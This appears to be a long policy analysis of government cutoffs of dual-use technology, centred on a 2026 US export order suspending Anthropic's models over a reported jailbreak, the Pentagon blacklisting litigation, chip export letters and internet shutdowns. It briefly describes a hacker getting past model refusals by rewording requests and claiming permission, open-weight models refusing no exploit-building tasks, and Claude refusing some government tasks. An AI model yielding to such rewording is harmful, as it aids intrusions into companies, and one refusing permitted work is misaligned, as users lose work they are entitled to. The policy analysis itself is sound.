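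Katie Moussouris, the security executive who later read Amazon's report on Fable 5, joined the American delegation that renegotiated the controls. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted know-how exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks. BIS issued its own rule in October 2021, which took effect the following March. Most exports of the controlled tools need no individual licence, but exporters still need one for many government customers in countries such as China and Russia, and for anyone they have reason to think will break into computers without permission. Microsoft objected that researchers often can't tell whether a foreign colleague works for a government, but BIS kept the restriction.

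The 2013 controls did little at first to the companies they were meant for. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export licence in 2015 and withdrew it only in 2016, after a hacker published the company's emails. Europe adopted the controls years before the United States, so a study could have compared how many flaws researchers in each place reported, but nobody seems to have done one.

### Reporting jailbreaks after June 2026

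Amazon's researchers did not have to worry about such a licence when their findings about Fable 5 reached the government. But the case may still affect whether companies share such findings, because a single report led to a major product being withdrawn from every customer.

An anonymous cybersecurity lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) thought the order would mainly discourage AI developers from working with the government voluntarily. The lawyer argued that a developer that disagrees with officials' findings has little reason to help them produce more. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that broad restrictions could push people to get round them in less transparent ways.

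Developers also have a reason to be less frank about their own products. Anthropic had warned for years that advanced AI could be dangerous, and *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (Reuters, 2026) reported that some observers thought the company had partly brought the order on itself. Rivals may conclude that candid warnings make such orders more likely. The entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky wrote on X that the order "changes the rules for the entire industry".

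The opposite argument is that cutoff powers encourage developers to report flaws, because others may report them first. Anthropic did not report the flaw, and at least six companies called officials about the model within a day. A developer that hides a serious jailbreak risks a customer, investor or competitor finding it, which would give officials a much stronger case for a cutoff than they had in June. Hiding a flaw is also riskier for Anthropic now that Lutnick has said he could restore the licence requirement if the company breaks its promises to share information.

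Those promises, which Anthropic published on 30 June, go further than its earlier practice. Besides reporting significant jailbreaks, it will let officials test the new safeguards and will take part in the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws, so that researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 that could help hackers. A team will watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

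The programme encourages reports but also changes who sees them first. Researchers who use it report to Anthropic, which decides whether a finding is significant enough to pass on. Anthropic can fix a flaw before officials feel pressed to act, which is good for everybody if Anthropic judges findings honestly. Officials who distrusted its judgement in June may not be reassured.

The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others is partly meant to give governments an agreed standard for when to act. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

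- how far it takes an attacker beyond what other tools already offer
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others could find it

On Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first two criteria. It might score high on the others, since it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials who worried about how easy the bypass was and a company that stressed how little it revealed could both have been right. The scale would not have settled their argument unless they had also agreed on how to weigh the scores.

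Large companies have kept talking to the government since June. Anthropic and OpenAI both worked with officials on their releases, and Amazon is helping to write the scale. But each company had just seen the government take its own product or a competitor's off the market. Fear may have motivated their cooperation, just as it could motivate silence, and their cooperation doesn't show whether they are withholding findings.

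Figures on reported jailbreaks would help show whether researchers are holding back, but they are hard to interpret without a baseline. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the order, and the HackerOne programme began afterwards. A fall in reports could mean that safeguards had improved or that researchers had become less willing to report flaws. The effect is most worth monitoring among independent researchers, who have no lawyers or government contacts to protect them. In the earlier cases, the people who suffered most for being open, or who decided to publish less, were a professor and a student.

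## Cutoffs used for punishment, bargaining and political control

A government that can suddenly cut off access to a technology can also use that power against a critic, a trading partner or a protest movement. Officials nearly always cite security, and the concern is often real, so improper motives are hard to prove. The Defense Department's blacklisting of Anthropic in early 2026 is the best-documented American case because the company sued and the government had to produce its internal records.

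### The blacklisting of Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it received an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets on its own.

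In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

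Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential rather than dangerous to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

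Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

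The government personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Department of Homeland Security put up firewalls against it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, later wrote the justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

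Any government may change suppliers, and an agency that stops buying Claude violates nobody's rights. Hegseth's order to contractors went much further. On its face, it barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts.

### What the California court decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 27 days after the two posts, but suspended it for a week to let the government appeal. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, the day the six-month phase-out would have ended.

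Anthropic's main claim was that the government had retaliated against it in breach of the First Amendment. It had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Much of the evidence of motive came from officials' own statements. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

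The government then had to show that it would have done the same anyway. It argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract clause was reason enough. Lin rejected this argument because the same restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The government had also told her that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, so accepting the clause would not have protected the company.

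The Fifth Amendment claim was about procedure. Unless there is real urgency, the government must warn a company before labelling it a security threat and let it answer the evidence. Anthropic saw the basis for its designation only after it sued. The copies of Claude in defence systems do not change, Anthropic cannot access them or shut them down, and the department tests each new model before using it. Michael's memo had nevertheless warned that Anthropic could disable or change Claude in the middle of a military operation. That fear would have been reasonable for the models Anthropic hosts for the public, as the June shutdown showed, and the company could have explained the difference in one meeting.

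Lin also found that Hegseth had broken the statute he cited, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. She read this to mean covert acts, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The statute also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the records contain no such discussion. Defence regulations require a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who held a different post, wrote it. The government conceded that no law authorised the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

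The government won on some points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. She ruled for several bodies that had taken no part, including the Federal Reserve's board and the Social Security Administration. She also ruled for five agencies, including the Commerce Department, on one statutory claim because they had taken only interim steps. She stressed that the Defense Department could still choose another AI supplier.

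### The opposite result in Washington

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies can challenge such exclusions only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that they also said Anthropic was likely to "suffer some irreparable harm".

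The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample reason to see a risk. Claude had sometimes refused tasks for government users, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left officials unsure whether it would work when they needed it.

Lin had considered the same incidents and found little of substance in them. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. In the case of the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about how the military was using Claude. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

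Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The 2018 Act refers to "any person" where the older statute says "adversary", and it covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as close to "control", which makes a company's motives irrelevant, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the Act for "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's definition would cover any contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable.

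The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a good reason for an army to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to punish a supplier that had already offered to help with the switch.

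The two courts contradict each other more directly on free speech. Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that the company's support for AI regulation played no part. He did not have to address the ban on all commercial dealings, which was the hardest part of the February orders to explain as a purchasing decision.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Samuel Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not decided by 20 November. The government's appeal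 against Lin's injunction was also still pending in October. According to MeriTalk, the split between the rulings means that the Pentagon's contractors can't use Claude in their work for it but may use it elsewhere.

Before any ruling, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic predicted that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had a stake in the dispute, and nobody could test its forecast because of the injunction. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin replied that growth after the injunction showed little about what the measures would have done.

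### Whether the June export order was also retaliation

The February orders make the June order look more suspicious. Lutnick was one of the officials Anthropic sued in March, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* records, and the company asked Lin for final judgment on 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls and, according to Rozenshtein, wrote of throwing Anthropic out of the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move."

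The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because the release of Fable 5 and Amazon's report explain the date better than a court filing does. Hegseth's post shows that he was pleased, but Lutnick signed the letter, and nobody has shown that Hegseth influenced it. An official seeking revenge would also be unlikely to get his pretext from one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Even if the government asked Amazon for feedback, as one source claimed, it is normal to ask a trusted company to test a powerful new model.

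The treatment of other models is better evidence of retaliation. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking skills. Even Anthropic's small, cheap model wrote the exploit from Amazon's report in the company's tests, so if that exploit was the reason for the order, officials should have worried about many other products too.

Officials answered that they feared Mythos's overall ability, not one exploit. The delay to GPT-5.6 two weeks later supports their account, because it shows they also wanted to restrict a rival's strongest model. Anthropic got a binding order and OpenAI a polite request, but Anthropic had refused to withdraw its model, while OpenAI agreed to the request.

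The controls ended after 18 days, which seems to be evidence against retaliation, but Lin's reasoning about February weakens that argument. She thought officials might well have made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public, so their willingness to negotiate did not rule out a wish to punish.

Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the blacklisting dispute, thought the June order had a more plausible legal basis than the February one. The June letter, as reporters described it, also contained no insults like Hegseth's.

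A useful test, which Lin applied, is whether officials would have done the same without the grudge. They probably would have wanted some limit on any model as capable as Fable 5, but they would have been less likely to give a company they trusted only 90 minutes to take it down. A court might have settled the question by making the government produce its emails, but Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

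### The 2025 letters and the trade talks with China

BIS's "is informed" letters are also convenient in a trade dispute because they are fast and private. On 4 April 2025, while the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets made from them, which carmakers and weapons makers need.

On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier American limits. The company took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. There was a serious security argument for the restriction. Although the H20 was slow at training AI models, its fast memory made it good at running them, and members of Congress from both parties had asked for limits on it months earlier.

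On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. The chip had not changed in those 96 days. Lutnick said on television the next day that the decision was part of the agreement with China on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction as a negotiating chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied Trump in person.

In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales in return for licences. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for export licences. The companies had little reason to challenge it, since they might have lost the licences by suing.

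Nvidia sold very few H20s in China after the reversal. Chinese officials questioned whether the chips contained hidden controls and discouraged companies from buying them. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, this time for 25 per cent of sales, although in April his administration had treated the weaker H20 as an unacceptable danger.

The letters on chip-design software are a clearer case of bargaining. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens dominate the market for this software, which engineers use to lay out the billions of components on a modern chip. In late May 2025 BIS told the three companies they needed licences to supply China, citing a risk of military use. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts. Around the same time, BIS cited the same risk in letters that stopped shipments of ethane, a gas that Chinese factories turn into plastics.

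American and Chinese negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and worked out terms under which China would approve exports of rare earths and the United States would lift its countermeasures. BIS withdrew the software and ethane letters on 2 July, 40 days after the first ones. The danger from ordinary chip-design software and ethane is unlikely to have arisen in May and ended by July, although chip-design software has military uses and BIS had controlled the most advanced kinds since 2022.

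That September, Synopsys partly blamed the restrictions for disappointing results, saying Chinese customers had started fewer new designs. Its shares lost about a third of their value in a day.

The letters gave negotiators something to trade for the magnets that American factories needed, but the bargaining damaged BIS's credibility. Outsiders usually have to take its findings of risk on trust. A foreign government that has seen BIS trade away two of those findings has good reason to answer the next one with an offer or a countermeasure.

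### Internet shutdowns

Governments cut off the internet more often than any other dual-use technology. Protesters use it to organise, soldiers and terrorists use it to communicate, and nearly everyone else uses it for work and family. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, more than in any earlier year. Myanmar had 85 and India 84. The count includes blocks on a single app and outages in a single district as well as national blackouts, so it is a better measure of how often officials impose shutdowns than of how many people they cut off.

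Egypt's government cut off internet access in 2011 through a handful of providers. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, three days into mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the largest providers stopped announcing routes to their networks, which made those networks unreachable from the rest of the world. Mobile phone companies also suspended service, and Vodafone said Egyptian law obliged it to comply. One small provider, Noor, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. Some Egyptians dialled into foreign providers over landlines.

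Despite the shutdown, the protests grew on 28 January and spread to many more parts of Cairo. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the blackout helped cause this, because people who could no longer follow events at home went outside to find out what was happening and gathered close to where they lived. This is plausible, but activists had already called for large protests that Friday, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. The government restored the internet on 2 February, and Mubarak resigned nine days later.

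Comparing many shutdowns gives stronger evidence than one dramatic case, but officials cut the internet when they expect trouble, so violence may follow a shutdown without being caused by it. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), Jan Rydzak studied daily records of protests in India in 2016. Violent protest increased during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was unpredictable. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march needs more coordination than a riot, so a blackout makes the march harder to organise but does little to prevent the riot.

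Anita Gohdes found that government forces in the Syrian civil war killed significantly more people during internet blackouts. She thought the pattern fitted planned military offensives in which the blackout kept the opposition from coordinating. Blackouts used this way may help a government win a battle, but that is not evidence that shutdowns protect the public.

The Indian government cut off internet, landline and mobile service in Jammu and Kashmir on 5 August 2019, when it revoked the region's special constitutional status. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended the measure by asking how he could cut communications between terrorists and their leaders while keeping the internet open for everybody else. Officials face the same problem with any dual-use technology. The region saw less unrest at first than many had feared, but India had also sent in tens of thousands of extra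 troops and detained thousands of people, so nobody knows how much the blackout contributed.

Slow mobile internet returned in stages from January 2020, at first only for approved websites. Fast mobile internet came back in February 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began.

Iran had prepared for shutdowns by building a domestic network that can keep banks and official websites running when international connections are closed. On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests that had begun over the collapse of the currency, the government cut almost all international traffic and much of the phone system. Some people got around this with smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, which the government tried to jam. Security forces killed thousands of people in the same weeks. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups reported many more. The blackout made the killings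 much harder to document, which may have been part of its purpose.

Access began to return in late January, but Iran cut it again when the war with the United States and Israel started on 28 February. That blackout lasted more than a month. A government under air attack has a better security reason for a blackout than one facing demonstrators, but Iranians also lost warnings and news of their families.

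Estimates of the economic cost vary in quality. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost of Egypt's five-day shutdown at $90 million or more, counting lost telecommunications and internet services but not tourism or call centres. The monitoring group NetBlocks estimated that Iran's January blackout cost more than $37 million a day. Kashmir's chamber of commerce claimed losses of about $2.4 billion by the end of 2019, a figure that also includes the effect of curfews and closed shops. Top10VPN, which reviews tools for evading blocks and so has an interest in the subject, estimated a worldwide cost of $7.7 billion in 2024. Such totals usually multiply a country's output by the share that depends on the internet, and they overstate the loss when people only delay their purchases.

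### Which checks worked, and how quickly

| Cutoff | What ended or limited it | Time from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, 2026 | Lin's injunction | 27 days |
| Exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 Act | Nothing so far; the appeals court upheld it | Ruling after 206 days |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Negotiation and a new classifier | 18 days |
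| H20 chip, 2025 | Trade deal and lobbying | 96 days to a promise of licences |
| Chip-design software, 2025 | Trade deal | 40 days |
| Egypt's internet, 2011 | The government, as protests continued | 5 days |
| Kashmir's internet, 2019 | The government, after a court set limits | 158 days to the ruling; 18 months to full service |

Anthropic's first case was the only one in which a court acted quickly. Judge Lin could act within weeks partly because Trump and Hegseth had posted their reasons publicly, and those posts became the best evidence against them. Private letters give a judge much less evidence. An official who had learned from the case and wanted to punish a company would send a short, neutrally worded letter and post nothing online.

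Outside support helped Anthropic in court but did not protect its business. Microsoft filed a brief on its side in March, as did a group of employees at its competitors OpenAI and Google. But many customers reconsidered their contracts because of the blacklisting, which increased the pressure on the company long before anyone had tested the government's claims. In June, customers and security experts pressed officials to lift the export order. It ended quickly, though probably more because of Anthropic's concessions than because of this pressure.

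Allied governments had little visible influence. British and European complaints about the June order did not get their institutions early access, because Lutnick cleared American organisations first. China got the software letters withdrawn in 40 days because it could withhold something the United States needed.

Late court rulings may still set useful precedents. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor in Kashmir, challenged the 2019 shutdown there in India's Supreme Court within days. In January 2020 the court held that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders, but it did not order the government to restore service. When another group asked for fast mobile internet that May, the judges referred the matter to a committee of senior officials, including one from the ministry defending the restrictions.

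In May 2011 an Egyptian court fined Hosni Mubarak and two of his former ministers 540 million Egyptian pounds, about $90 million, for the damage that year's internet and mobile phone shutdown did to the economy. The country's top administrative court cancelled the fine in 2018.

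## What a cutoff could and could not stop in frontier AI

The June order was able to take two models offline because Anthropic controlled access to them. Many AI models now run on computers that their developers do not control, and some dangers arise inside a company before any customer is involved. Even a complete shutdown of a hosted model helps only to the extent that attackers lack an equally good alternative. By December 2026, downloadable models had matched each of the two models on at least one measure.

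### Where an order could take effect

| Where the model runs | Who could receive an order | How fast it could work | What would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Hours | Use of rival models |
| Cloud resellers | The developer or the cloud company | Hours | Copies in customers' closed systems |
| Inside the developer | The developer | Hours, but outsiders can't check | Whatever the order doesn't mention |
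| Open-weight model | The developer, before release; hosting sites, afterwards | Hours before release; never complete afterwards | Every downloaded copy |
| Stolen weights | A data centre that runs them, if anyone finds it | Weeks or longer | The thief's use, without safeguards |
| A foreign company's model | American hosts and app shops | Days to months | Use everywhere else |

Cloud resellers did not slow the June cutoff much. Anthropic also sells Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Lutnick wrote only to Anthropic, but customers of those cloud services lost the model too, and they waited longer to get it back because Anthropic restored its own services first. Copies in a customer's closed system are harder to stop. For example, only the Pentagon could turn off the copies of Claude in its own systems.

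An order could also tell a company to stop using a model itself. Lutnick's letter applied this restriction only to Anthropic's foreign employees, so American staff could lawfully go on testing the models or using them for research. Anyone with an account could confirm that the public service had stopped, as Willison did with his script. Outsiders can't check internal use this way, so officials would have to rely on the company's word, an informer or inspectors with access to its systems. A company that can't sell a model also keeps the computers that were serving customers, and could use them for internal work.

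A cutoff of an open-weight model has to come before release. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile it gave access to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An order could have worked during those two weeks, but only the Chinese government could have issued one.

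Once a developer releases a model's weights, others can run the model without the developer's involvement. When CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, wanted to test Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it rented. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that anyone who hosts the model this way can get round its safeguards. The government could order American data centres to stop running such a model, but this would become less effective over time as models that run on home computers improve. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home computer trail the best models by a year or less.

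Stolen weights present a similar problem, with less chance of a warning. A thief would need data centre chips to run a frontier model for many users, so a cloud company might find the copy and delete it, but a foreign intelligence agency would use its own data centre. Cutting off the public service after a theft would hurt lawful customers while the thief kept the only copy without safeguards.

American officials can't give orders to a foreign developer, but they have power over the American companies that host or sell its models. They can also make the developer's work harder, as BIS did in November 2026 with its rule on rented chips. Such rules may slow the development of new Chinese models, but they can't withdraw models already released.

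### How far behind the substitutes are

Someone who loses access to a closed model will probably switch to the best one still available. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much that person would lose by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of general ability.

On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Fable 5 was the first closed model to reach that level, when it was released 177 days earlier. Even if Lutnick had kept his order in force, Amazon would have given away a model with about the same general ability as Fable 5 on 1 December. By then the best closed model, Fable 5.2,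 scored 368.

Open models may be more than three months behind. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests in spring 2026 and found a gap of four to six months on public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. CAISI found signs of this too. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's newest models for coding, but CAISI's own unpublished test put it well below an Anthropic model from February.

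For hacking, the government's stated concern, the gap is also wider than Raschka's overall figure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

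AISI later tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that the June order had covered, on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges and that neither finished the hardest one. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. If these ranges are a fair test, an indefinite ban on Mythos 5 would have kept its hacking ability scarce for less than five months.

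The ban would still have meant something in June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and CAISI thought it was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model gets a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and has to build the most powerful attack it can. These were the scores, with the closed companies' outer safeguards switched off:

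| Model | Share of available points |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, restricted) | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, public) | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed, public) | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21% |

An attacker with GLM-5.2 was clearly worse off than one with full use of a Mythos model. But GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was cheaper and less likely to refuse. It refused most openly malicious questions but none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI also saw no refusals on hacking tasks or on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. In AISI's tests, a long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. An attacker who wants to try thousands of poorly defended targets may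 care more about price than about the model's skill.

Closed rival models were also available. While Mythos 5 was offline, OpenAI made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive and more capable, and it beat Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI offers its specialised hacking models only to vetted users, so this helped security teams more than criminals. But the order was meant to keep the most dangerous hacking ability out of circulation, and vetted users could still get a comparable product.

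### What customers and allied governments did after 12 June

The cutoff annoyed customers. More than a hundred technology executives eventually signed the letter asking Lutnick to lift it, according to Bloomberg Government, complaining that he had "taken the best models away from defenders". Lawyers began advising companies to plan for losing a model. The law firm Baker McKenzie suggested building in redundancy across several models, but warned that this could be costly and inefficient.

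It's harder to tell whether customers did anything about it. The best public data come from services that pass software developers' requests on to many companies' models and measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On Vercel's service, open-weight models handled 56 per cent of tokens in August 2026, a majority for the first time, according to Kitson (2026), *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

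OpenRouter, a larger service, has seen a similar shift towards Chinese models, many of them open-weight. In one week of September, Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion tokens and American ones 21.8 trillion (Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026)). The week's total was 127 trillion, so these two figures probably count only the most popular models.

Chinese models took the lead on OpenRouter around the start of May, some six weeks before Lutnick's letter, so their lead isn't good evidence that the order drove people away from American AI. The start date comes from counting back from the week that ended on 22 November, which was the 30th in a row in which Chinese models led, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

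Price explains more. The average price of a token on Vercel's service fell by 23.2 per cent in August. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that software agents, which call a model many times to finish one task and repeatedly reread their own work, were sending 79 per cent of its tokens by November, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. Anyone running such agents has a strong reason to choose a cheap model. Total use also grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, so most of this traffic was new and had never gone to Anthropic.

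The order may still have driven some customers away, but data from these services would be a poor way to detect that. Their users are developers who already switch between models, and a hospital or law firm with its own contract would not appear in the figures at all. Anthropic's billing records could settle the question by showing how many Fable 5 customers came back in July and how much they used it.

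Allied governments announced plans for AI of their own at about the same time. RUSI lists a European Commission package on technological sovereignty that includes a strategy for open-source software and a law to expand European computing capacity. In Britain, a group that includes the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The order gave supporters of these plans a good argument, as the blurred GPS signal did for Galileo, but it didn't cause them, because plans of that size take more than a few days to prepare.

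Some countries have chosen a cheaper route. RUSI points out that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that a group in Latin America launched its own model, Latam-GPT, in February. Every government or company that does this moves some of its AI use beyond the reach of an American order. Allies could achieve only so much by asking, according to RUSI. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France days after the order, but the meeting was inconclusive.

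### A worked example

The benefit of a cutoff can be written as a product of four numbers:

harm averted = misuse attempts × share passing through the point of control × extra capability over the next best tool × share not evaded

The third number ranges from 0, if an attacker would do just as well with another tool, to 1, if the attacker could do nothing without this one. Because the numbers are multiplied together, a cutoff achieves almost nothing if any of them is close to 0.

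Suppose the government shuts down a hosted model for 18 days over a jailbreak. The values below are illustrative, except the extra capability for the universal jailbreak, which is loosely based on CAISI's scores. An attacker who has to move from Mythos Preview (57 per cent) to GPT-5.5 (41 per cent) loses a little under a third of the score. The extra capability for the narrow jailbreak is close to zero, because Anthropic found in tests that cheaper models could do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report.

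| | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts that could use it in 18 days | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share passing through the point of control | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Extra capability over the next best tool | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Share not evaded | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harm averted, in fully assisted attempts | 1.8 | 135 |
| Value at $100,000 an attempt | $0.18 million | $13.5 million |
| Loss to a million lawful users at 50 cents a day | $9 million | $9 million |
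| Net result | −$8.8 million | +$4.5 million |

The share passing through the point of control is only half because many attackers don't need the newest model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with two closed models that were no longer at the frontier by June 2026. He was careless, and edited a CV with his full name on it on a server he was using for attacks. The models flagged only ten problems in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request and said he had permission. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer.

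The share not evaded is high because a worldwide shutdown leaves attackers no account to borrow. It is below 1 because some attackers will have already saved working exploit code that the model wrote, which a cutoff can't take back.

With these values, a cutoff over a universal jailbreak does more good than harm only if the extra capability is above 0.2. A rival release can push it below that within days. If a nearly as good open-weight model came out and the extra capability fell to 0.05, continuing the order would avert $2.25 million in harm, less than the harm it would cause.

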